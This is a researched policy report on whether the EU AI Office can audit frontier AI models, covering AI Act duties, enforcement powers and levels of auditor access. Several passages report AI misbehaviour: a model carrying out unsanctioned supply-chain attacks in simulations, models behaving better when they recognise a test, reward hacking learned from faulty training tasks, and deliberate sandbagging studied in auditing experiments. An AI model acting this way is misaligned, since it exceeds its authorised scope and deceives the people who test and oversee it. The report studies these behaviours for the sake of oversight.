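# Can European regulators hire enough technical staff to audit frontier AI models themselves?

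## The EU rules for the most capable AI models and who enforces them

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. One chapter covers companies that develop the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents. Those with the most capable models must assess what harm the models could do, reduce the danger, and answer for it to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission in Brussels. Supervision usually starts when a company sends the AI Office a report concluding that its newest model is safe enough to sell. Staff there must then decide whether to accept the report or test the model.

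The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies with the most capable models got additional questions about their safety duties. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on recent safety incidents, as Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). In both cases, regulators first receive the company's own account.

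### Which models the law covers

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A model is the trained program, and a system is a product that someone builds with it, such as a chatbot or a tool that sorts job applications. The rules for systems depend mostly on what people use them for. The Act bans a few practices and sets strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring or border control. The rules for models depend on how general and capable the model is.

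A general-purpose AI model can competently do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The legal definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, excludes models that are still in research or prototyping and have not reached the market. Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission added a rule of thumb. According to its *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, or single calculations on decimal numbers) and it can produce language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) takes roughly that much computation, and a model of that size is small by current standards.

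The Act makes the "provider" responsible, meaning whoever develops the model and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever its headquarters are. A firm that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. These rules therefore do not cover most firms that fine-tune models.

General-purpose models with systemic risk are a much smaller category, and the one that matters most here. Systemic risk means, roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI.

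A model belongs in this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the law presumes that a model qualifies once its training has used more than 10^25 operations in total, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros, and reports that only "a handful of companies" were developing models of this class.

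Computation is a rough stand-in for capability, with the advantage that a company can count it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. But better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations, and cheaper chips bring the threshold within reach of more companies. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold as technology advances. The text in force since 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25 operations.

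A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it, and can argue in the notification that the model is less capable than its training suggests. The Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. It can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise it. Both decisions require people who can judge what a model can do, so the AI Office needs technical staff before it reads any safety reports.

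### What providers have to do

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to:

- keep technical documentation on the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training;
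- appoint a representative in the EU if the company sits elsewhere.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the documentation duties and the need for a representative, unless the model carries systemic risk.

Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties under Article 55:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
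- assess the systemic risks and reduce them;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model, and the hardware it runs on, against attack and theft.

Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate its own model and document the adversarial tests. It does not require the AI Office to repeat them, though other parts of the Act allow the office to run its own. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, complain that the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about how much computation a company has used. The organisations campaign for stricter enforcement, but they seem to be right about the wording of Article 55. Even deciding whether a model crosses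 the 10^25 threshold starts with the provider's own computation figure.

### The Code of Practice

The Act states these duties briefly. It requires companies to evaluate their models in line with the state of the art and to reduce risks, but it doesn't name specific tests or say how low the risks must be. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies, researchers and civil society. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security is only for those whose models carry systemic risk.

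Signing the Code is voluntary. Kroet (2025), reporting for Euronews, counted about 26 companies among the first to sign. The list on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign, saying the Code restricts innovation, and it is still not on the list. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on it either.

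Signing the Code mainly changes how the Commission checks a company's compliance. The European Commission (2025) promised signatories that its enforcement would focus on whether they keep to the Code, which gives them a more predictable regulator and less paperwork. A company that hasn't signed has the same duties under the Act, but has to show that it meets them by "alternative adequate means". This probably makes more work for the AI Office, because its staff have to assess whether the company's own method is adequate before they can judge whether the company followed it.

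Signing the Code doesn't prove compliance. Under EU law, companies that follow an official technical standard often get a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities assume they comply until somebody shows otherwise. The Code carries no such presumption, according to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). For a year, until August 2026, the AI Office also treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

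### Who enforces what

Only the European Commission can enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, and it does so through the AI Office. National authorities cannot open their own cases against a provider over its duties for a model, but they can ask the AI Office to obtain information they need for their own work.

Each member state's market surveillance authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems. These authorities check whether products on sale follow the rules, and they now cover AI products too. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI systems that the EU's own institutions use.

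The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026, made the AI Office in Brussels the only supervisor for two groups of AI systems. The first is systems whose developer, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models, is an example. National authorities still supervise a recruitment tool that an unrelated firm builds on the same OpenAI model. The second group is systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, as defined in the EU's Digital Services Act. The AI Office therefore now supervises an AI assistant inside a big social network, whoever made the model.

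Part of this was already in the law. The older wording, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75* prints alongside the new, gave the AI Office powers over systems whose provider had also made the model. The Omnibus turned those powers into an exclusive competence, widened it to corporate groups and added the platforms. It also left some systems from the first group with national authorities:

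- systems related to products under EU product-safety law, such as toys and lifts;
- safety components of critical infrastructure;
- certain systems of police forces, border authorities and financial institutions;
- systems for the administration of justice.

All this gives the AI Office work that has little to do with auditing frontier models. For example, when a national authority asks it to look into one of these systems, it must say within four months whether it will act. The legislators evidently saw the problem, since they added a paragraph to the Act stating that the AI Office shall have adequate resources to enforce it. The preamble to the Omnibus regulation also refers to "a sufficient number of permanent personnel" with technical expertise. But neither passage changes the EU's normal budget procedure or sets a number of posts.

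### The AI Office inside the Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not an independent agency. The Act defines it as a function of the Commission, and any reference to the AI Office in the law legally means the Commission. The Commission created it in a January 2024 decision and placed it in its digital policy department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology. The Office therefore recruits under the Commission's staff rules, and its fines are Commission decisions. The responsible commissioner is Henna Virkkunen, Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy.

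Supervision is only part of the AI Office's job. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, including four whose names suggest work on research, innovation or the use of AI: Excellence in AI and Robotics, AI Innovation and Policy Coordination, AI for Societal Good, and AI in Health and Life Science. A headcount for the whole Office is therefore a poor measure of how many people supervise models.

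That work belongs mainly to the other two units. Under the structure the Commission presented in May 2024, the Regulation and Compliance unit does the legal work of coordinating the application of the Act with the member states and contributing to investigations and sanctions. The AI Safety unit does the technical work of identifying the systemic risks of very capable models, looking at possible countermeasures and developing ways to evaluate and test models. If the AI Office is to audit a frontier model with its own staff, most of them will have to come from the AI Safety unit. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, supports the Office's work on testing and evaluation as Lead Scientific Adviser.

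### The timetable

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the means to enforce it, including fines, came a year later. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces the original text, which excludes the article on fines from the 2025 date. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

| Date | What changes |
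|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce those duties, with fines if necessary |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and border control |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys |

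The extra time for older models makes little difference to frontier models, because a model that first came onto the market in autumn 2026 had to comply immediately. The two later dates matter more for staffing, since the AI Office will supervise some of those high-risk systems.

August 2026 changed less than the table suggests, because the AI Office had already spent the first year receiving information from providers and holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discusses how a company assesses and reduces the risks of its models. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026) says these talks remain the "first tool of choice". The Office plans to continue and if anything intensify them, and to reserve its formal powers, including access to a model for testing, for when talks are not enough.

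## What company documents show and what only testing the model can show

How far the AI Office can get without testing a model depends on what the companies' documents must contain.

### What providers write down

For a model with systemic risk, the legal minimum is the technical documentation listed in Annex XI of the AI Act. The provider has to describe:

- what the model is for, its architecture, number of parameters, release date and licence;
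- how the company trained it, with the main design choices and the reasons for them;
- where the training data came from and how the company selected it;
- how much computation and energy the training used;
- how the company evaluated the model, by which criteria and with what results;
- any adversarial testing, and changes such as fine-tuning for safety.

The last two items apply only to models with systemic risk.

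The Code of Practice requires two more documents, but only from companies that signed its safety chapter. The safety and security framework is the company's general policy. It sets out levels of risk, the point at which a risk becomes unacceptable, the safeguards for each level, and who in the company is responsible. The model report applies that policy to one model. The company uses it to argue that the remaining risks are acceptable, explain its safety margin, and list the conditions under which the argument would fail. The report also includes evaluation results, any reports by external evaluators, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

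These documents are extensive, but companies control much of what goes into them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Code sets the points at which a company must disclose information but lets the company decide what is relevant at each one. Lena grants that companies must justify some things, such as their criteria for accepting a risk. Even so, two complete reports can be very hard to compare.

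### Checking a cyber-risk claim on paper

Suppose a company reports that its new model falls below its threshold for serious cyber risk because the model solved only 34 of 226 hacking challenges. This example is hypothetical, but the score comes from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI on the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol received that score on a set of challenges called FrontierCyber. The newer GPT-6 Astra solved 86.

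A competent reader can first check the report against the company's framework. If the framework lists four ways a model could help attackers and the report has results for only two, the report is incomplete. The reader can then check whether both documents use the same threshold, whether the model name and date match the released version, and whether the score in the summary agrees with the detailed results.

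Checking the method, including how the company scored refusals, takes more expertise. A model trained to decline dangerous requests may decline a test task it could easily have done. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra's abilities, which risks overstating what the model can do. A company that counted them as failures could report a low score for a very capable model. If the report gives the number of refusals, the reader can calculate the score both ways.

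The choice of test matters at least as much. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, compares two of OpenAI's results for that model. The model scored 100% on a test called ExploitBench, but 39% on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months. OpenAI published both results, but a company could quote only the first to show that its model was dangerous, or only the second to show that it wasn't.

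A reader can easily spot missing error bars and sometimes calculate them. A score of 34 out of 226 is 15%. If the challenges are a random sample of similar problems, the usual 95% interval runs from about 11% to 20%. So if the company had set its threshold at 18%, this result wouldn't show whether the model is above or below it. But the interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of challenges, so it would be just as narrow if the company had tested the model badly.

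Bad testing is the main problem that company documents don't reveal, and often the fault is weak elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, tools, extra training or more computing time. A report may describe all of this and still leave the reader unable to tell whether another week of work would have doubled the score. Even specialist testers have this problem. The Decoder reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned that its tests may slightly understate what openly downloadable models can do, because it had not tuned those models for the tests.

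Selective reporting is also hard to detect. A company may have run a dozen versions of a test and written up only three, and the write-up will still look complete. The random samples help a little because they show whether the model refused, ran out of time or struggled with a broken tool. But there may be only five samples, and if a faulty tool spoiled one run in twenty, five random samples would include none of the spoiled runs about 77% of the time.

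The tested version may also differ from the one on sale. Companies often keep training a model until shortly before release, and they can give it new tools or more computing time afterwards. The document normally names a version, but a reader cannot independently confirm that the company tested that version and then released it unchanged.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. In December 2026 Anthropic published misbehaviour scores for four of its models from an automated audit, where lower is better. The largest, Fable 5.2, had the best score at 2.67, and the smallest, Haiku 5.5, had the worst at 3.19. But Fable 5.2 also scored highest on awareness of being tested, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Its good misbehaviour score may partly reflect that awareness. Anthropic published this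 caveat itself, but if it had left out the awareness score, nothing else in the results would have pointed to the problem.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within the scope that its users had authorised. In September 2026, AISI reported that, in its simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that a target relies on) more often than previous OpenAI models. Both findings can be true, since the two organisations ran different tests. But someone who read only OpenAI's document would have had little reason to suspect what AISI found.

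### Levels of access

An auditor who wants to go beyond the documents can ask for more access in stages, each more intrusive for the company than the last. The Act provides for several of these stages, including access to source code.

| Level of access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor may find |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Read the company's account and compare its parts | Gaps, contradictions, poor methods |
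| Queries through an interface | Give tasks to the product that customers use | Results that don't repeat, safeguards that fail |
| Queries with safeguards removed | Give the same tasks to a version that refuses little or nothing | What the model is able to do |
| Internal records and logs | Compare the report with all tests, incidents and computing records | Unreported results, wrong versions, unreleased models |
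| Weights and source code | Retrain the model, study its internal activity, read the software for training and testing | Abilities or goals that queries miss, errors in the tests themselves |

The order is approximate. Some companies would rather give an outsider a version of the model without safeguards than share their incident records, and anyone can download the weights (the trained parameters) of an open model without learning how the company tested it.

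The difference between the second and third levels matters most for a cyber-risk claim. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to OpenAI, Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick the model into helping with attacks, while Sol refused 59%. An auditor who could use only the public product would therefore get far fewer useful answers from Astra and might conclude that it was worse at hacking. Tests with the safeguards on are useful, but they mostly measure the safeguards, and someone who stole the weights or found a way past the refusals could use the underlying ability.

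Auditors can counter selective reporting by reading internal records, which include the tests that a company left out of its report. These records can also reveal models that outsiders don't know about. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic disclosed in December that it had three unreleased models. The newest scored 186.3 on the company's internal capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. An auditor who queried only public products would not have found the unreleased models.

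Some companies have begun to offer this kind of access voluntarily. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. This would give evaluators much more than a model report does, but it is still only a plan, and a company can withdraw a voluntary offer.

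An auditor could see the effects of a training mistake by querying the model, but would need the source code or training records to find the cause. Much of a modern model's training consists of practice tasks in which software scores the model's attempts. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic uses thousands of these tasks, and a scoring mistake in even one can teach the model to pursue points at the expense of the real goal. Anthropic has linked some recent incidents to faulty practice tasks.

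### How much access an audit needs

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues made the first full argument for deep access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They define black-box access as being able only to send the model inputs and look at its outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal activity, and lets the auditor retrain the model. Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, such as documentation, code, training data and the company's own test results.

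The number of possible inputs is far too large for anyone to try more than a tiny share. An auditor with the weights can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards a harmful answer, and so finds failures much faster than by guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model briefly to see whether a suppressed ability comes back, because safety training often hides an ability without removing it. An auditor who can see inside the model also doesn't have to rely only on its explanations of its own behaviour, which are often unreliable.

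Casper and colleagues argue that auditors don't need their own copy of a model, so companies wouldn't have to hand their most valuable secret to every auditor. Auditors could run their methods on the company's servers through a special interface, or work at a secure site, with legal penalties for leaks. This seems a good solution in principle, but someone still has to build the interface and check that it does what the company says it does.

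The best experimental support so far comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The experiment was small, with only one model. The training data probably also helped the successful teams, so the result supports access to records about as much as access to weights.

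Even with access to a model's weights, auditors may miss a concealed ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team train models that deliberately underperformed on tests, while a second team tried to identify them. The second team could not do so reliably, even when it examined the models' internal activity. Further training on correct examples was the most promising way to recover the hidden ability, but it sometimes made honest models look as if they had been underperforming on purpose. So Casper and colleagues appear to be right that queries alone can miss a concealed ability, though deeper access improves an auditor's chances of finding one without guaranteeing it.

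How much access an auditor needs also depends on the test result. If the auditor sees a model break into a well-defended network, there is no need to inspect its weights to know that it can. Deep access is most useful when the model fails and the auditor has to find out why.

### The UK's December 2026 test

AISI published a result of the first kind on 1 December 2026. It tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was AISI's hardest test of this type to date. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the aim was to see whether a model could find and exploit a way into a properly secured network on its own.

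In AISI's earlier networks, the designers had planted a weak route for the models to find. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these networks, The Last Ones. The attack had 32 steps, and AISI estimated that it would take a human about 20 hours. The model completed it in three of ten attempts.

Zero Energy had no planted route. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which puts the test at the third level of access.

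| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

In one run, GPT-6.2 Astra needed only 5 hours and 18 minutes, at an estimated cost of $50. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its networks before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer.

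At the median price, all twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would have cost about $2,000, far less than the cost of five months of expert work on the network. Test results also depend on elicitation, including how long each run is allowed to last. More than half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took over 42 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after 40 hours, which might have seemed a sensible limit, it would have recorded most of those successes as failures and could have concluded that the model was much less dangerous. A company that sets a shorter limit in its own tests can get a reassuring result without intending to mislead.

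The test also had weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) discloses that a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended, so the results don't establish how often they would have succeeded from the planned, harder starting point. The network also had no active defenders, who would normally watch for an intruder and lock the account. And AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, between 10 and 13 November. A regulator that based a fine on such a test would have to expect the company's lawyers to raise all of these points.

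OpenAI had already classed GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cyber capability when it launched the model in mid-November, and AISI said its findings supported that rating for both Astra models. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI reserved this level for models that could, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy comes fairly close to that description, except that it has no defenders.

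A regulator that believed OpenAI's document would have reached the right conclusion about the model's abilities. This is only limited evidence for document review, because OpenAI was admitting to a danger. A company's document is harder to trust when it rates the model as safe, because a false rating would let the company avoid costly precautions. The test also didn't show whether the released product is safe enough, because AISI had turned off the safeguards. In a model report, a company has to argue that the risk is acceptable with the safeguards in place. To check that claim, an auditor would need a second round of tests on the product as customers get it.

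### Training compute

Testing can't establish how much computation went into a model, because a finished model carries no reliable trace of the number of operations. The EU's 10^25 threshold depends on that number. Outsiders estimate it from chip counts, prices, the model's apparent size and the length of the training run, and they are often wrong.

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published rare information about how much computation the company uses to train its models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stated that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He attributes this to better algorithms. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training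 with OpenAI's*, he thinks these algorithms have made training computation an insufficient guide to what a model can do.

A thread on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), shows how fragile outside estimates are. In it, the user Vladimir_Nesov revised his figures for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. He had assumed they were trained on the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but now guessed 25,000. To fit the new number, he also had to change his assumptions about the model's size, the number format used in its calculations, how efficiently the chips ran and the amount of training text, all of which Anthropic knows but outsiders can only guess.

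In March 2025, Anthropic contacted a writer after he published an article. According to his note, which Willison (2025) reproduces, the company told him that Claude Sonnet 3.7 would not count as a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

For the AI Office, a company's public correction is little better than an outside estimate. "Fewer than 10^26" could mean nine times the EU threshold or half of it. And as Vladimir_Nesov pointed out in the same thread, a claim about "most" models means the strongest ones could have used more. Only the training run's records of which chips ran, for how long and on what can settle the matter for a particular model.

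Some of those records could come from outside the company. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that outside parties, such as the cloud companies that rent out the chips, could verify the amount of computing used in training without revealing trade secrets. That would work for a developer that rents its computers from an independent firm, but less well for Google, which trains its models in its own data centres.

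### What testing cannot show

A successful attack proves that a model has an ability under the test conditions, but a failed attack proves much less. Suppose a model fails all ten attempts to break into a network. If the attempts are independent, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A model that succeeds once in twenty attempts on average would fail all ten about 60% of the time, yet an attacker who made a hundred attempts with it would almost certainly get in.

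More attempts would reduce this uncertainty, but they wouldn't help if every attempt used the same poor prompt or lacked a useful tool. Someone may find a better method months after the release and show that a model that passed its tests is more capable than anyone thought. The problem is probably growing. METR, a research group that measures the abilities of AI models, reports that the skills that matter for AI research itself are getting harder to measure as they improve (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

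Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI notes that its simulated networks have lacked defensive tools, active defenders and any penalty for setting off an alarm. An easily detected attack that succeeds there might fail within minutes at a bank. AISI's finding about unsanctioned supply-chain attacks also came from simulations, so it doesn't establish how often the model would carry out such attacks in ordinary use.

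Some duties have little to do with how the model behaves. Providers must protect their models against theft, for instance, and testing the model won't show whether a former employee still has a working password. An auditor would learn more from the access logs, the reports of outside security reviews, and a conversation with the people who run the servers.

The same goes for a company's decisions. Martino Lena describes how OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway because it regarded the model's alignment as the main safeguard. Tests could measure how much harder monitoring had become. To judge whether the decision was responsible, an auditor would want to know who made it, what evidence they had, whether anyone objected and what would have made them delay the release. Some of that should be in the model report, and most of the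 rest is in internal messages, minutes of meetings and the memories of the people who were there.

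## How the Commission can move from asking for documents to testing a model

The AI Act gives the Commission the power to demand much of this internal material, and access to the model too. Its powers run roughly from mild to severe:

| Power | Article | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | 91 | When it needs them to assess compliance |
| Test the model | 92 | When the information falls short, or to investigate a systemic risk |
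| Request changes or withdrawal from the market | 93 | When "necessary and appropriate", though some changes require a test first |
| Fine the company | 101 | When the company broke the rules or ignored a request, intentionally or negligently |

The Commission doesn't have to climb every step. It can fine a company for breaking the rules, for example, without ever testing its model.

### Requests for information

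*Article 91*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the Commission request the documentation that providers must keep, plus "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. That wording seems broad enough to include unreported test runs, access logs or the minutes of a release decision, as long as the Commission can explain why it needs them. The Scientific Panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own work.

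Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and specify the information required. Specifying the information well requires staff who know which details matter. If the AI Office asks for a company's cyber evaluation results, it will probably get only the results the company chose to write up. To get the rest, staff would have to ask for every run of a particular test, including the time limits and the number of refusals.

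According to Mätzler, the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a simple request is the softer of two kinds, because the company can decline to answer, though it faces a fine if its answer is misleading. The AI Office seems to be following the same pattern. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a new request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one. A company can therefore probably delay the process by one round of letters.

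### Structured dialogue

Before it requests information, access or measures, the AI Office may invite the company to a "structured dialogue". Before a request for access, this dialogue is meant to cover the company's internal testing, safeguards and other procedures for reducing systemic risk. It would also be a good time to ask which versions of a model exist and which tools the company's own testers use.

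A structured dialogue has more legal weight than the informal compliance talks that the AI Office prefers to start with. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines. It gives the Commission five years to fine a company for a breach, and an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period.

If a company offers to reduce a systemic risk during a structured dialogue about possible measures, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare the matter closed. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with competition cases, in which companies end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. Such a deal could save the AI Office a lot of work, but its staff would still have to judge whether the promised safeguard is effective.

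### When the AI Office may test a model

Under *Article 92*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model for one of two purposes:

- to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, where the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient;
- to investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model with systemic risk, in particular after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel.

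In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states. The Board has no veto.

Before the AI Office can test a model for compliance, it has to request information under Article 91, read the answer and conclude that it isn't enough. Documents a company volunteered probably don't count, because the AI Office didn't gather them under that article.

The AI Office therefore needs staff who can tell what a developer's documents are missing. The hypothetical report on 34 solved hacking challenges might omit the number of refusals or lack a sensible time limit, and an official who only checks for the required sections wouldn't notice either problem. Spotting such gaps takes much the same expertise as running the test. The AI Office can't assign generalists to the documents and reserve its specialists for testing, because the generalists might never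 find a reason to test.

The systemic-risk route doesn't require a prior request for information. Christoph says it is available when the Scientific Panel issues an alert, but the words "in particular" suggest that an alert is only one possible trigger. The AI Office could presumably also act on an incident report or another government's test results. It would still have to tell the company why it was demanding access, so this route also needs specialists.

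A qualified alert is a formal warning from the Scientific Panel. According to Article 90 on ai-act-law.eu, the panel can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the criteria for the systemic-risk category. Article 92 refers only to alerts about a concrete risk. An alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. It also needs the support of at least a simple majority of the members, according to the rule reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. With 60 members, that means 31 votes. The Commission can then decide whether to use its powers.

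### Who tests the model and what they can demand

The AI Office can evaluate a model with its own staff, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation on its behalf. The Commission can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. It can also find experts through an open call, which may produce a standing list for later cases, or through public procurement.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any ties to AI companies, including shared owners, managers, staff or resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such ties don't automatically disqualify anyone. This flexibility is probably necessary because many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned it by working with the developers. Irregular, for example, has worked with OpenAI. Being strict about contracts may leave the Commission with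 very few candidates, but being lenient would give the company's lawyers grounds to challenge the expert's independence.

The company can object to an expert, but it can't veto the appointment. The European Commission may dismiss an expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the person doesn't meet the criteria. Experts must also keep the company's secrets, and the Commission has to assess their information security before it appoints them.

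On access, the Act itself is brief. It mentions APIs (interfaces through which software sends queries to a model), "further appropriate technical means and tools", and source code. The implementing regulation is much more specific. The Commission may demand:

- internal access, up to everything that the company's own employees have;
- the model's weights;
- access to the infrastructure that hosts the model;
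- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while it runs.

This comes close to the white-box access that Casper and colleagues argue for. The regulation doesn't mention versions of the model with the safeguards removed. But if the provider's own testers have such a version, the Commission can probably demand it too, because a provider must not impose constraints that "materially impede" the evaluation.

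The Commission may set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, since a slow or restricted connection could easily ruin a test that lasts as long as AISI's Zero Energy runs. It may also require the company to switch off logging of the regulator's activity where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the company could see which weaknesses the testers were looking for, or train the model on their questions before the next test.

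A decision demanding access to a model has to specify the technical means, components, conditions and deadline. So the AI Office needs a fairly detailed test plan, and probably the staff to carry it out, before it sends the demand.

### Measures and withdrawal from the market

Article 93, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the Commission request three kinds of measures from a provider. The first is compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which set out the mostly documentary duties of all general-purpose model providers. The second is reducing a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The third is restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

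Testing matters because the Commission can't use this power to demand risk-reduction measures, such as stronger safeguards, unless it has evaluated the model. It can't avoid this requirement by ordering the company to comply with its systemic-risk duties, because those duties are in Article 55, which it can't enforce this way.

Withdrawing a model doesn't explicitly require an evaluation. It only has to be "necessary and appropriate", although a court would be unlikely to accept such a drastic step on weak evidence. A regulator without testers could therefore demand better documentation and, in theory, take the model off the market, but it couldn't order safeguards, which would often be the more sensible response. For those, it would have to rely on the company's voluntary commitments and the threat of a fine.

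The implementing regulation adds interim measures for emergencies. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests, the Commission can act temporarily on a prima facie finding, meaning that a first look at the evidence suggests the company has broken the rules. It can even stop a model from coming onto the market. None of the four articles in the Act mentions interim measures, so a company would probably argue in court that the Commission had given itself a power the legislators hadn't granted.

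### The fine for refusing access

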